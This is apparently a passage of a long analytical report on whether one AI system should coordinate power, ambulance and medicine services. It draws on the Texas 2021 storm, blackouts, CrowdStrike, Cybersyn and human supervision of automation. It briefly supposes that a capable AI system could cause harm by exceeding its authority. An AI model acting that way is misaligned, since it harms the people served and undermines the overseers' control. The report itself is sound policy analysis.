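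About 40% of voters in the eligible areas tried to register by phone, and 72% of those succeeded, so roughly seven in ten voters never registered and the algorithm could not assess them. A better model would not have helped them, but village registration desks might have.

### Rare events, lost signals and changing behaviour

Learned systems need examples, and the worst emergencies provide few. Only about 260 of the 5,065 river basins in Li's analysis had a recorded 100-year flood. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained an LSTM on 196 Swiss basins and then gave it extreme rainfall. Its predictions could not exceed a ceiling well below the highest flows in its training data. However, *Deep learning rainfall-runoff predictions of extreme events* found that LSTMs remained relatively accurate in severe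 floods compared with conventional models. These findings are compatible, because a model may outperform others in most severe floods and still be unable to predict a record one.

Disasters also damage the equipment that supplies the data. Google's new flood model is partly protected because it doesn't need live readings from river gauges and can keep running when one of its weather sources fails. Phone data are more fragile. If an earthquake destroys the phone masts in a district, software that looks for unusual calling patterns may receive nothing from the people who most need help.

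People change their behaviour in response to the system. In London, delays caused repeat calls that made the delays longer. If Togo used phone records every year, people might change how they used their phones to qualify. Even without such tactics, the model's precision fell by 10–14% when it or its data were about 18 months old. Residents who have packed up for several false flood alarms may ignore the next warning.

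Waiting for a person can still be dangerous. Nearing and colleagues cite estimates that early warning systems reduce flood deaths by up to 43%, but forecasts must arrive before the flood to save lives. Togo's poorest households needed money within weeks, and in the Texas winter storm of 2021 grid operators had only minutes to prevent a total blackout.

The right balance between speed and false alarms can also change during an emergency. The Copenhagen software raised an alert whenever its estimate passed a threshold the researchers had set in advance. Sending 28 extra ambulances for each additional cardiac arrest may be sensible on a quiet day. In a heatwave that has doubled the number of calls, doing so would take some ambulances from patients who needed them more, so somebody would have to notice this and raise the threshold.

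## What would one system gain by coordinating all three, and what could it not know?

A system coordinating all three services could detect and plan around conflicts that separate agencies miss. The best-documented example occurred in Texas in February 2021, when engineers cut power to some customers to save the grid, including facilities that supplied gas to power plants. But a shared list of critical sites would have prevented much of that damage, and coordination could not have thawed frozen equipment. A central system would also depend on local people to report what they know, and they sometimes have reasons to exaggerate or stay silent.

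### Planning across services

In the heatwave from the first section, suppose the grid operator has to cut 50 MW at five o'clock, and disconnecting any one of four districts would be enough.

| District | What else depends on its electricity |
|---|---|
| North | The vaccine store, whose generator has fuel for one hour |
| East | Traffic lights on the main ambulance route |
| South | The ambulance call centre, whose generator has fuel for two days |
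| West | A cooling centre that opened at noon and has 300 elderly people inside |

The four districts are electrically identical. An engineer using last spring's list of critical sites would cut off East or West to protect the vaccine store and the call centre. A system with live data from every service would cut off South instead, because the call centre there can run on its own generator.

Such a system could also create an option that no single agency has. If it sent a fuel tanker to the vaccine store at five, it could safely cut North's power from six, and the outages could then alternate between North and South. The grid operator has no tankers, and the medicines agency doesn't know which district will lose power next.

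Supporters can also argue that separate agencies already trade one service off against another without meaning to. When an engineer cuts power to East, ambulance patients are worse off, although nobody decided that they should be. A single system with explicit weights would at least make such choices visible.

Most of these gains need only shared information. An engineer who could see the state of every generator on a map could cut off South without any authority over ambulances. Common authority matters when services compete for the same resource. If a hospital and the vaccine store both need the only tanker, somebody has to choose between them before the fuel runs out.

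### The Texas storm of February 2021

In the early hours of 15 February 2021, power plants across Texas were failing in extreme cold, a few hours after demand had reached a winter record. The grid's frequency fell so low that engineers at ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, had nine minutes to stop about 17,000 MW of plants from disconnecting automatically. Losing those plants could have blacked out the entire grid. Deliberately cutting power to some customers brought the frequency back above the danger level after a little over four minutes.

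More plants then failed. ERCOT shed load for nearly three days, reaching 20,000 MW at the peak. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the power cuts, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

Staff of FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid, wrote the official account, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). They found that ERCOT was right to shed load, but that local companies had not protected some of the most important customers. Gas-fired plants made up about half of ERCOT's capacity, and the facilities that extract and process their gas need electricity. Most of the gas facilities surveyed were not on the companies' lists of critical customers. ERCOT had not foreseen the danger, partly because it orders load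 shedding but doesn't carry it out.

Cutting off gas facilities can make load shedding partly defeat itself. Suppose every 100 MW of load shedding deprives power plants of enough gas to generate 20 MW. To close a gap of 1,000 MW, engineers shed 1,000 MW and lose another 200 MW of generation, so they shed 200 MW more and lose another 40, and so on. If *k* is the generation lost for each megawatt shed, then

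total load shedding = original gap / (1 − *k*)

With *k* at 0.2, the total is 1,250 MW. With *k* at 0.5, it is 2,000 MW.

Nobody knows the real value of *k* in Texas, but it was probably modest. Loss of electricity caused 23.5% of the fall in gas production across the region, or 21.5% by another figure in the same report, while freezing and other direct effects of the weather caused 58%. Some gas facilities lost power because of storm damage rather than load shedding, and FERC and NERC couldn't separate the two. They found, however, that 60% of the gas-fired units with fuel problems had already failed or cut their output before any load shedding began.

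Gas supply problems in turn caused 27.3% of the failures at power plants. If the effects were proportional, loss of electricity at gas facilities would account for about 23.5% of those failures, or about 6% of all plant failures. This crude estimate suggests that the feedback between gas and electricity worsened the disaster but was not its main cause. The grid was minutes from collapse, so even a small extra loss was dangerous.

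### What a list could have prevented

| Loss in the storm | Would a shared list of critical sites have helped? | Would a joint live view have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Load shedding cut off working gas facilities | Yes, in most cases | Yes, and it could have protected fewer circuits |
| Planners relied on gas plants that had no guaranteed fuel | No, but plant owners could have reported their contracts | Yes, if it included the contracts |
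| The same districts stayed dark for days | No, a longer list would have made this worse | Partly |
| Wells and power plants froze | No | No |

Staff at two transmission operators in a neighbouring grid area avoided the first problem by phoning gas companies during the storm. They either kept the companies' circuits on or checked that the companies had generators.

A Texas law of June 2021 set up a committee to map the state's electricity supply chain and update the map every year. It also required regulators to decide which gas facilities count as critical, and only facilities that have prepared for extreme weather can qualify. This condition is sensible because protecting a gas well's electricity supply does little good if the well freezes anyway.

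However, each circuit added to a protected list leaves fewer to share the power cuts. ERCOT ordered cuts of 14–28% of demand on 15 and 16 February. Local companies also had to hold back at least 25% of demand for automatic load shedding, and to protect hospitals and police stations. They had so few circuits left that they struggled to rotate the outages. If they had also protected every gas well, other customers would have waited even longer in the cold.

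This is the clearest case for a joint live view. It could have shown which wells had already frozen, which gas facilities had generators, and which ones supplied plants that were still running. Engineers could then have kept power on at the sites that mattered that night and cut it to the rest.

Software can provide that view without controlling anything. The US Energy Department's North American Energy Resilience Model is meant to combine models of gas, electricity, water and telecommunications networks and simulate failures in those networks. The inquiry team used it to understand how the gas and electricity networks depended on each other.

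Better information would also have improved the forecasts. The Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator north of ERCOT, had expected almost 30,000 MW from gas plants that winter. At the worst point, fuel problems made more than half of that unavailable. The forecasts had included plants at full capacity even when they had no firm contract for gas or its delivery. FERC and NERC recommended that plant owners tell grid operators how much of their capacity is reliable in cold weather, which depends on honest reporting and does not require AI.

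In other cases, people probably understood the dependency and had no good option. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations. A joint system might have found them electricity elsewhere, but only by taking it from other customers.

### The price of anarchy

Economists have an argument for central coordination that applies even when every agency is competent. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley et al., 2025) describes the price of anarchy as the gap between the outcome when everyone acts in their own interest and the best possible outcome for the group. Mathematicians usually express it as a ratio.

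Suppose 100 relief vehicles from different organisations have to reach a flooded town by one of two roads. The first always takes 60 minutes. The second is shorter but narrow, and takes 60*x* minutes, where *x* is the share of vehicles using it.

Each driver prefers the second road, because it takes less than 60 minutes unless everybody uses it. So everybody does use it, and the trip takes all of them 60 minutes. A central planner would instead minimise the average time:

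average time = 60(1 − *x*) + 60*x* × *x* = 60(1 − *x* + *x*²)

The average travel time is lowest when *x* is one half. Fifty vehicles then take 60 minutes and the other fifty take 30, for an average of 45. The price of anarchy is 60/45, or about 1.33.

No vehicle arrives later than before, but drivers on the first road have a reason to abandon the plan. One who switched to the second road would arrive in about 31 minutes instead of 60, while delaying each of the fifty vehicles already there by 0.6 minutes. If enough drivers switched, the average travel time would climb back towards 60 minutes. The planner therefore needs either authority over the drivers or their agreement.

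A simple rule, such as sending vehicles with even number plates down the first road, would achieve nearly all of the gain in this example. On any road network where travel times rise linearly with traffic, letting drivers choose their own routes increases the average time by at most a third compared with the best coordinated routing, as it does here. The potential gain from coordination is larger where congestion builds up more sharply, or where conditions change too fast for a fixed rule.

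The planner's calculation also assumes that the travel times are known. If water has just covered the second road, the first driver to reach it will see the flooding before it appears in the planner's data.

### RAND's simulation of AI on the grid

Tapia and colleagues, at RAND, used a game-theory model to study what happens when more and more companies on a grid adopt AI. They adapted an earlier model in which some players run power plants and others, called load aggregators, buy electricity for groups of customers. In simplified form, the model measures the welfare of the whole system as:

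welfare = benefits to aggregators − costs of generation − *λ* × |supply − demand|

Here *λ* is a large penalty for any imbalance. Each player tries to increase its own benefit or reduce its own cost, but shares the penalty with the other players.

One randomly chosen player at a time may change its output or consumption, unless a communications fault has cut it off. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(*T* × payoff), where *T* is a constant, so actions with higher payoffs are more likely, but it occasionally makes a bad choice.

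In the main experiment, players with AI could consider every possible action, while those without it could consider only actions close to their current one. This restriction represented cautious people with limited time. The researchers varied the number of AI players from one of each type to twelve, and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each case.

With few AI players, welfare generally rose to near its best level, about −15,000 on the model's scale. As more players gained AI, more runs settled at a poor equilibrium of about −4.5 million. The exact level of adoption at which this began is unclear because the paper's references to its charts conflict.

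The poor runs seem to have started with one large mistake. A player that can choose any action will occasionally choose a very harmful one. The next player may be unable to compensate, because a power plant can do only so much about an aggregator's error, and that player may also make a mistake of its own. Players without AI acted as a buffer because they could make only small mistakes, which others easily corrected.

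The researchers then limited the AI players to actions near their current one, but let them keep their other advantages. Welfare settled at about −970,000, much worse than in the best cases but far better than in the poor equilibrium. On these figures, the limit improves average welfare if more than about 21% of unrestricted runs would end in the poor equilibrium. The system also remained stable when the researchers gave AI players only faster decisions, more reliable communications or a better chance of picking the best action.

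Tapia and colleagues suggest that the loss may be the price of anarchy and that a central authority might recover it by moving several players at once, but they didn't simulate one. They recommend having humans oversee AI in critical infrastructure or restricting it to less critical roles.

The study is a working paper without formal peer review, and it has serious limitations. The researchers couldn't fully reproduce the original model's results. They tested only one algorithm, on a grid with no overloaded lines or cascading failures. They also represented the "AI" only as a wider choice of actions, with the same tendency to make occasional errors, whereas a real system might check large changes more carefully.

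The results support bounded autonomy more directly than they support a single system. A single AI could avoid the price of anarchy because it wouldn't compete with itself. But it could still make a rare, large mistake, with no cautious players to limit the damage.

### Hayek's argument about local knowledge

The best-known argument against central planning is that no planner ever has all the relevant facts. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) made this argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, though he accepted that if one planner did have them, finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic. Much useful knowledge concerns what he called "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine standing idle or a surplus that could cover a shortage. This knowledge is spread among many people, changes daily and is often contradictory.

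A faster computer doesn't answer this objection, since Hayek had already assumed that the calculation was possible. He also didn't think more statistics would help, because officials compile them by treating different things as the same, and the differences may be important. A national database might record 40 ambulances in a region, but the station manager knows that one has a failing gearbox and that only two crews can drive the mountain road at night. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" must make the decision.

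But he also recognised that local people need to know about the rest of the economy, and his solution was prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why.

Technology has weakened part of Hayek's argument. A thermometer in a vaccine fridge, a satellite receiver in an ambulance and an electricity meter can send readings on conditions that no central office could have followed in 1945. A language model can also read messages that don't fit into statistics, such as a nurse's note about a flooded road. But somebody still has to notice such a problem and report it, and people often don't realise which facts the centre needs.

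Texas provides evidence of both the limits and the benefits of central coordination. About 81% of the freeze-related failures at power plants happened at temperatures above the minimum the plants were supposedly designed to withstand. A central system that relied on those stated limits would have predicted that the plants would keep running. But local knowledge wasn't enough either. Gas companies knew that their equipment needed electricity, and grid companies knew which circuits they planned to cut, but many of them never shared this information with each other.

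### Bids on the grid and requests from clinics

Electricity markets are a practical answer to Hayek because they combine local knowledge with central calculation. In the ERCOT market, companies submit offers on behalf of power plants and bids on behalf of buyers. An owner who offers electricity at 40 dollars per megawatt-hour has already considered the plant's fuel, its staff and the state of its machinery. The grid operator can run economic dispatch using the offers and the limits of the lines, without knowing these details.

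This arrangement needs a common unit, a reason to bid honestly and a way to check the result. The unit is dollars. Owners have a reason to bid honestly because they may lose the sale to a competitor if they ask for too much, and may have to run at a loss if they ask for too little. A meter then shows whether the plant delivered the power. A company with few competitors can still profit by asking for more than its costs, and the Texas market didn't ensure that plants had fuel in a storm.

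These conditions do not hold for clinics when medicines are free. Suppose two clinics each need 60 boxes, but the agency has only 100 and divides them in proportion to requests.

| What the clinics request | Sent to A | Sent to B | Total shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both request 60 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| A requests 120, B requests 60 | 67 | 33 | 27 |
| Both request 120 | 50 | 50 | 20 |

By doubling its request, A gets seven more boxes than it needs, while B loses 17. B will probably exaggerate next time. If it does, the division becomes equal again, but the agency can no longer learn anything about need from the requests. A manager who exaggerates isn't necessarily selfish, since patients go without when their clinic receives too little.

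A different rule can remove the temptation to ask for too much. The agency could give each clinic what it requests up to a cap, and set the cap so that the stock just runs out. Clinics that need less than the cap get everything they need, and asking for more doesn't help the others because they only receive the cap. But a large hospital should have a higher cap than a village clinic, so the agency still needs independent information about how many patients each one serves.

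The system in Sierra Leone avoided much of this problem by using records of what clinics had given to patients instead of their requests.

An agency could also give clinics a budget of points to bid with. A clinic that spent many points on antibiotics would have fewer left for malaria drugs, so it would have less reason to exaggerate its needs. This might work for regular deliveries, where managers can learn from one quarter to the next. But the agency would have to decide how many points each clinic deserved, and patients would suffer if their manager bid badly.

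In a sudden disaster, bidding is much less useful. A caller whose father has collapsed can't compare his need with everyone else's, and dispatchers have to decide in seconds. A hospital that has lost its communications can't bid. Relief agencies can agree on prices or shares for fuel and transport before a disaster, but afterwards they have to combine whatever reports arrive with inspections, sensor readings and judgement.

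The reply to Hayek therefore works best for electricity, where bids are easy to collect and check. It works partly for routine medical supplies and poorly for the first hours of an emergency, when coordination may be most valuable.

### Project Cybersyn and the strike of October 1972

Chile tried to coordinate much of its industry from one place in the early 1970s, when Hayek's argument was already well known. By the end of 1971, the government of elected socialist president Salvador Allende had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industrial companies. It needed a way to manage them, so Fernando Flores, an engineer at the state development agency, invited the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help.

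Their design, Project Cybersyn, had four parts, according to the historian Eden Medina, in *Project Cybersyn*:

- a network of telex machines, which send typed messages over communication lines, to link factories with the capital, Santiago;
- statistical software to detect unusual changes in production and predict whether they would last;
- a simulator for testing economic policies;
- an operations room where officials would see the results and make decisions.

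The government had access to only one mainframe computer for the project, but the team found 400 unused telex machines in storage. The software was harder to complete. Chilean researchers had to study every nationalised company to decide what to measure and what range of values was normal. Hayek's argument implies that this work would be needed, because the computer couldn't supply the local knowledge itself.

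Beer and Allende didn't want officials in Santiago to decide everything. *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (Medina, 2014) recounts that when Beer explained his plans, Allende insisted on a decentralised system with a role for workers. Beer later recommended that workers build the models of their own factories, because nobody knew the factories better. Although he and Hayek were on opposite sides of politics, they held much the same view of local knowledge.

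In October 1972, truck owners opposed to Allende began a national strike that threatened supplies of essential goods. The government extended the telex network beyond industry and used it to find out where fuel and materials were short, which trucks were available and which roads were open. The command centre had twenty telex machines, and Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive the strike.

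The strike supports the case for a joint view. Officials could match trucks, roads and shortages along a country more than 5,000 kilometres long, which no factory or ministry could have done alone. But the communications network was the useful part, and it carried messages written by people on the spot to people in the command centre, who acted on them. The forecasting software and the operations room don't appear to have been decisive, and Allende didn't visit the prototype room until the end of the year.

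The evidence also has gaps. The number of messages doesn't show how many deliveries they improved, and Beer had a stake in the project's success. No similar region went through the strike without telex to provide a comparison. Chile never completed the full system, according to MIT's description of Medina's book, and a military coup ended the work in September 1973, so nobody knows how well it would have managed the economy in normal times.

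Flores still considered Cybersyn useful, but even before the coup he had come to believe that it could not deal with inflation, the lack of foreign credit, falling copper prices or hoarding for the black market. Better software might have helped with some of these problems, but people hoarding goods had good reason to keep them out of the government's data.

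## How would a single system fail?

A local fault could spread through a single system, one error could affect every service at once, or one successful attack could reach all of them. Separate services can also fail in these ways, and some have. Joining them might make failures rarer, but each failure would do more damage. If losing all three services together does ten times as much harm as losing each at a different time, a single system would have to fail only a tenth as often as each separate service to do no more harm overall.

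The best evidence on how failures spread comes from two large blackouts. AI caused neither of them.

### The silent alarm in Ohio in 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, traced the start to northern Ohio and the control room of a utility called FirstEnergy:

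1. Shortly after 14:14, the software that alerted engineers to faults stopped working. Nothing warned them that it had failed, so they took the lack of alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy.
2. At 14:41 the server running the alarm software failed, and its programs moved automatically to a backup server. The alarm program was still frozen when it moved, and 13 minutes later the backup failed too.
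3. Automatic messages told the computer staff about the servers, but they didn't tell the control room. They restarted the main server at 15:08 without checking with the engineers that the alarms worked, and the alarms stayed frozen.
4. Meanwhile, from 15:05, power lines began to touch overgrown trees and disconnect. Other grid companies phoned with reports of trouble, but the engineers discounted them because their own out-of-date information showed no problem.
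5. At 16:06 an overloaded line disconnected. Its power moved to other lines, and relays disconnected lines and power plants faster than anyone could respond.

The engineers had almost two hours between the alarm failure and the final cascade. The investigators concluded that cutting at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, but nobody tried, and by 15:46 it may already have been too late.

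NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations, such as those responsible for trimming trees, and does not count "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. That is fair, but engineers who don't know their alarms are off have little reason to look for trouble.

This case supports arguments both for and against a single system. A regional coordinator, MISO, should have spotted the danger independently, but its monitoring program was out of action for most of the afternoon. This was partly because nobody had linked the program to live data on a power line in another operator's area. An analyst had also switched off its automatic mode to fix an earlier problem, then forgotten to switch it back on before going to lunch. A single system with all the data could have prevented the missing data link. But the neighbouring companies could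 phone with correct information only because their own computers still worked. If every control room had relied on the same frozen program, there might have been no reliable view of the grid anywhere.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout was much faster. The final collapse took less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power. An expert panel of 49 members, mostly from Europe's grid operators and regulators, published its final report in March 2026. The table combines timings from *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, with those in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

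| Time | What happened | What people or automatic equipment did |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power and voltage swung back and forth in two episodes | Operators reconnected lines and reduced exports, which calmed the swings but raised the voltage |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rose quickly as large wind and solar plants reduced their output | Operators had too little time to switch on more voltage-lowering equipment |
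| 12:32:57 | Spain lost 355 MW of generation near Granada | Protection disconnected a transformer because of high voltage |
| 12:33:16–12:33:18 | Spain lost another 1,655 MW in several provinces | More plants disconnected as the voltage rose |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency fell, and Spain and Portugal lost step with the rest of Europe | Automatic load shedding cut off customers |
| 12:33:21–12:33:24 | The remaining links to France disconnected and the grid collapsed | Protection opened the alternating-current lines |

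This blackout began with excessive voltage, whereas many involve a shortage of generation or overloaded lines. Lightly loaded power lines push voltage up. Power plants and coils called shunt reactors can bring it down by absorbing reactive power, which does no useful work but affects voltage. Spanish rules made wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was, so a plant that halved its output also halved the reactive power it absorbed. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing any, the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected.

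Each plant's automatic protection disconnected it to save its own equipment, but together these disconnections brought down the grid. Some plants also disconnected at a lower voltage than the rules allowed. Load shedding worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of generation. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) reports that cutting off customers reduced the flow on the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose even more.

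Operators had to switch the shunt reactors by hand. They had disconnected some minutes earlier, when the swings made the voltage too low, and only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. The panel recommended automatic control of the reactors. Its findings therefore support more automation of a fast, narrow kind, which doesn't require one system to run the whole grid or emergency response.

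A learned controller might not have helped. Lightly loaded lines contributed to the voltage rise, so a controller that followed RL2Grid's rule of acting only when a line is close to its limit would probably have stayed idle.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, including poor voltage control and generators that disconnected, and does not list AI among them. The Sun Malaysia reported that the chair of ENTSO-E's board said nothing in the panel's earlier findings pointed to a cyberattack. Some details will probably remain unknown. The panel could not establish why some plants had disconnected, because their owners had no recordings of the fault, according to a passage of the final report quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026).

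### Failures that pass between networks

The Iberian blackout also stopped trains, traffic lights and much of the phone network. Phone failures at power plants and local distribution companies then slowed the restoration of power, which took up to 16 hours in parts of Spain.

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev et al., *Nature*, 2010) models this kind of dependence between two networks, such as a power grid and the communications network that controls it. The model pairs every point in one network with a point in the other. A point stops working if its partner fails or if it loses its connection to the largest surviving part of its own network. One failure can therefore pass back and forth between the networks many times.

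If the points in a randomly connected network have an average of *k* connections each, a large part of it stays connected as long as more than 1/*k* of the points survive the initial damage. For two linked networks of this kind, the share has to be above about 2.46/*k*. With an average of four connections per point, a network on its own can lose up to 75% of its points before it falls apart, but a linked pair collapses after one network loses about 39%. The collapse is sudden, so there may be little sign that a pair is close to failing even when one network has lost 35% of its points.

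The model leaves out most of what happens in a real grid. A well-connected line can still overload, and a town cut off from the main grid can keep its lights on if it has its own power plant. Phone masts have batteries, and engineers can operate many substations by hand. Korkali and colleagues (2017) used more realistic models in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* and found that closer links between the grid and communications usually made the grid less vulnerable, because better information helped to control a cascade.

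The effect of linking services therefore depends on whether they can still work when the link breaks. In the heatwave, a shared system that alerts the ambulance service to power cuts is helpful, and if it fails, the service is no worse off than it was before the link. But if the ambulance service can't send crews without the system, a failure stops the ambulances.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

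An error can also appear in many places at once without spreading from one to another. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed computers running Microsoft Windows. CHDS's *CrowdStrike Outage* cites a Microsoft figure of about 8.5 million affected devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres.

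CrowdStrike corrected the update within an hour and a half. But many of the crashed computers could not start properly and download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts, cancelled non-urgent operations and appointments for the day.

During the CrowdStrike outage, authorities in about half of US states received reports of problems with emergency call centres' dispatch computers, according to Communications Daily (2024). *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) reports that callers in Phoenix and Portland could still get through, and staff handled their calls manually. It also reports that police in Middletown, Ohio, warned that emergency calls were not arriving and gave people other numbers to ring, and that firefighters in Columbus could not receive dispatch information in their vehicles. New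 Hampshire's call service switched to backup systems and had fully restored its main system by about 4 a.m., according to the New Hampshire Division of Emergency Services and Communications (2024).

These call centres belonged to different cities and states, and no single system ran them. They still had trouble on the same morning because they, or companies they relied on, used the same security software. Keeping services under separate management therefore doesn't make their failures independent.

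A shared error in an AI system could be harder to notice than a crashed computer. Suppose a model trained on data from mild summers assumes that diesel generators deliver full power at 42 °C. During the heatwave it would overestimate the backup supply at the vaccine store, the call centre and the hospitals on the same afternoon, while every screen looked normal. If three agencies had all licensed this model, they would probably all be wrong, whereas one of them might have the right figure if they used different software.

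### False data and stolen access

Unlike an accidental fault, an attack can be timed for the hottest afternoon of the year. An attacker can misuse a single system in two broad ways, by giving it false data or by taking over the accounts or software of the people who operate or supply it.

False data is easier to detect on the grid than elsewhere. Apart from small losses, the power entering a substation has to equal the power leaving it, so software can often spot a false reading. It can't check a vaccine store's fuel record this way. If somebody changed that record from one hour's supply to ten, a system that relied on it might cut power to the district where the vaccines are. A poorly protected database in one service could therefore affect decisions in all three.

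If each of the three services has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, and the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. An intruder at the medicines agency can interfere with medicines whether or not the systems are separate, but in a single system without internal barriers, the intruder might also be able to cut off electricity.

Separate systems can still be attacked together. In December 2015, attackers took over control-room computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. But they had to break into each company's network, and staff restored power within hours by operating switches manually.

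The supplier may be an even more valuable target than the operator. The disruption from the CrowdStrike update was accidental, but it showed how many organisations one supplier can disrupt in one night.

Supporters of a single system can argue that a small ambulance service may have nobody watching its network at night, while a central operator could afford a skilled security team. Centralisation would probably make a successful attack less likely but more damaging. A capable AI system might also do similar harm without any attacker, by exceeding its authority.

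### How reliable would one system have to be?

Suppose three separate services each have a 1% chance of failing in any year. One service failing alone causes 1 unit of harm, but all three failing together cause 30 units, because each service normally helps people cope when the others fail. For example, ambulances can take patients who depend on electric ventilators to a hospital during a power cut. These figures are illustrative.

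If the services fail independently, the expected loss is about 3 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.03 a year. Coinciding failures add very little, since the chance of all three services failing in the same year is one in a million. A single system with the same 1% chance of failure has an expected loss of 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 a year, ten times as much. To match the separate services, it would have to fail only once in a thousand years on average.

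But CrowdStrike showed that separate services also share some failures. If a share *s* of each service's failures hits all three at once, the separate services lose:

expected loss = 0.01 × [3 × (1 − *s*) + 30 × *s*] = 0.03 + 0.27*s*

| Share of failures that hit all three services | Expected loss per year with separate services | Yearly chance of failure at which a single system breaks even |
|---|---|---|
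| None | 0.03 | 0.10% |
| A tenth | 0.057 | 0.19% |
| Half | 0.165 | 0.55% |
| All | 0.30 | 1.00% |

Even if just a tenth of failures are shared, those failures account for more than half of the expected loss, and a single system has to be only about five times as reliable as each separate service. If the three agencies already depend on the same cloud company and security software, joining them adds less risk than it seems to.

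The result also depends heavily on how much harm comes from losing all three services at once. If that harm were 3 units instead of 30, a single system with a 1% chance of failure would do no worse than three independent services. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of coordination. A joint system that prevented more than 0.27 units of harm in an average year would be worth having even with a 1% chance of total failure.

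Engineers would find it very hard to show that a system fails only once in a thousand years. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, they would need about 3,000 years of operation without a failure, assuming failures happen at random. A hundred regions could collect this much experience in 30 years, but only if they ran the same system under similar conditions and their failures were independent. The system would also change in that time.

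Nobody has measured the failure rate of a single AI system across these services, because no such system seems to exist. Gartner's *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026) predicts such a shutdown by 2028. This consultancy forecast is unsupported and provides no failure rate for the calculation. It also covers any misconfigured AI that helps to control physical equipment, so even if it came true, it might provide little evidence about the risk of combining these services under one system.

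### Backup sites and copies of the same model

A single system can run on more than one computer. Its operator could keep a second site in another city, on a different power supply, and could pool three budgets to pay for better maintenance than a small agency can afford. Suppose each site has a 1% chance of failing in a year, and everything stops only if both are down together. If the sites fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Even if those failures always overlap, the expected loss is 0.003, a tenth of the loss from three independent services without backups.

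The advantage shrinks quickly if the two sites share faults. If a tenth of failures hit both, the chance of losing everything rises to about 0.11% and the expected loss to 0.032, roughly the same as for three independent services. If half of failures hit both, the expected loss rises to 0.15. For a fair comparison, the separate services should also have backup sites. If a tenth of failures were shared between each service's two sites, but none between services, their expected loss would fall to about 0.003, and the single system would again be ten times worse.

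A second site protects against fire, flood and broken equipment, but not against an error in the model if both sites run the same one. Copies that receive the same data will normally make the same mistake, so a vote among three of them would not usually catch it. In 2003, FirstEnergy's backup server failed because it had taken over all the main server's programs, including an alarm program that had already frozen.

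Using different models should help, but probably less than it seems. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked 27 programmers to write a program independently from the same specification, then ran a million tests on each version. The programs failed on the same tests much more often than chance would explain, partly because different people found the same cases difficult. AI models from different companies may also fail on the same cases, since they often learn from overlapping data.

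A backup that works differently from the main system is less likely to share its faults. In July 2024, staff in Phoenix could keep taking emergency calls because they could write down callers' details without Windows.

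## Can people supervise a system that decides faster than they can?

People can check a machine's decision if they have time to understand it, and they can set limits in advance for decisions made too quickly to check. They are much worse at watching a reliable machine for hours and then taking over when it fails. In experiments, people who could overrule a machine that was better than them at the task have often made its results worse, and in an emergency even a short wait for human approval can lead to deaths.

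### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Engineers automate a plant partly because they think its operators are slow and unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so the operators keep the rest. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this leaves people with the rare, difficult cases and takes away the practice they need to handle them.

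Suppose five engineers in a grid control room deal with 400 overloaded lines a year, or 80 each. If software takes over the 380 easiest, each engineer handles four a year, all of them hard, and may wait months between them.

Operators lose manual skills they don't use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, but after a year of only watching, they may overshoot and have to correct, as a novice would. They then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also forget how the plant behaves, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace that knowledge. She noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

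Operators also need to know what is happening when they take over. In manually controlled plants, they sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a person who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

Watching for rare faults is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can detect the faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and the engineers in Ohio in 2003 did not. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

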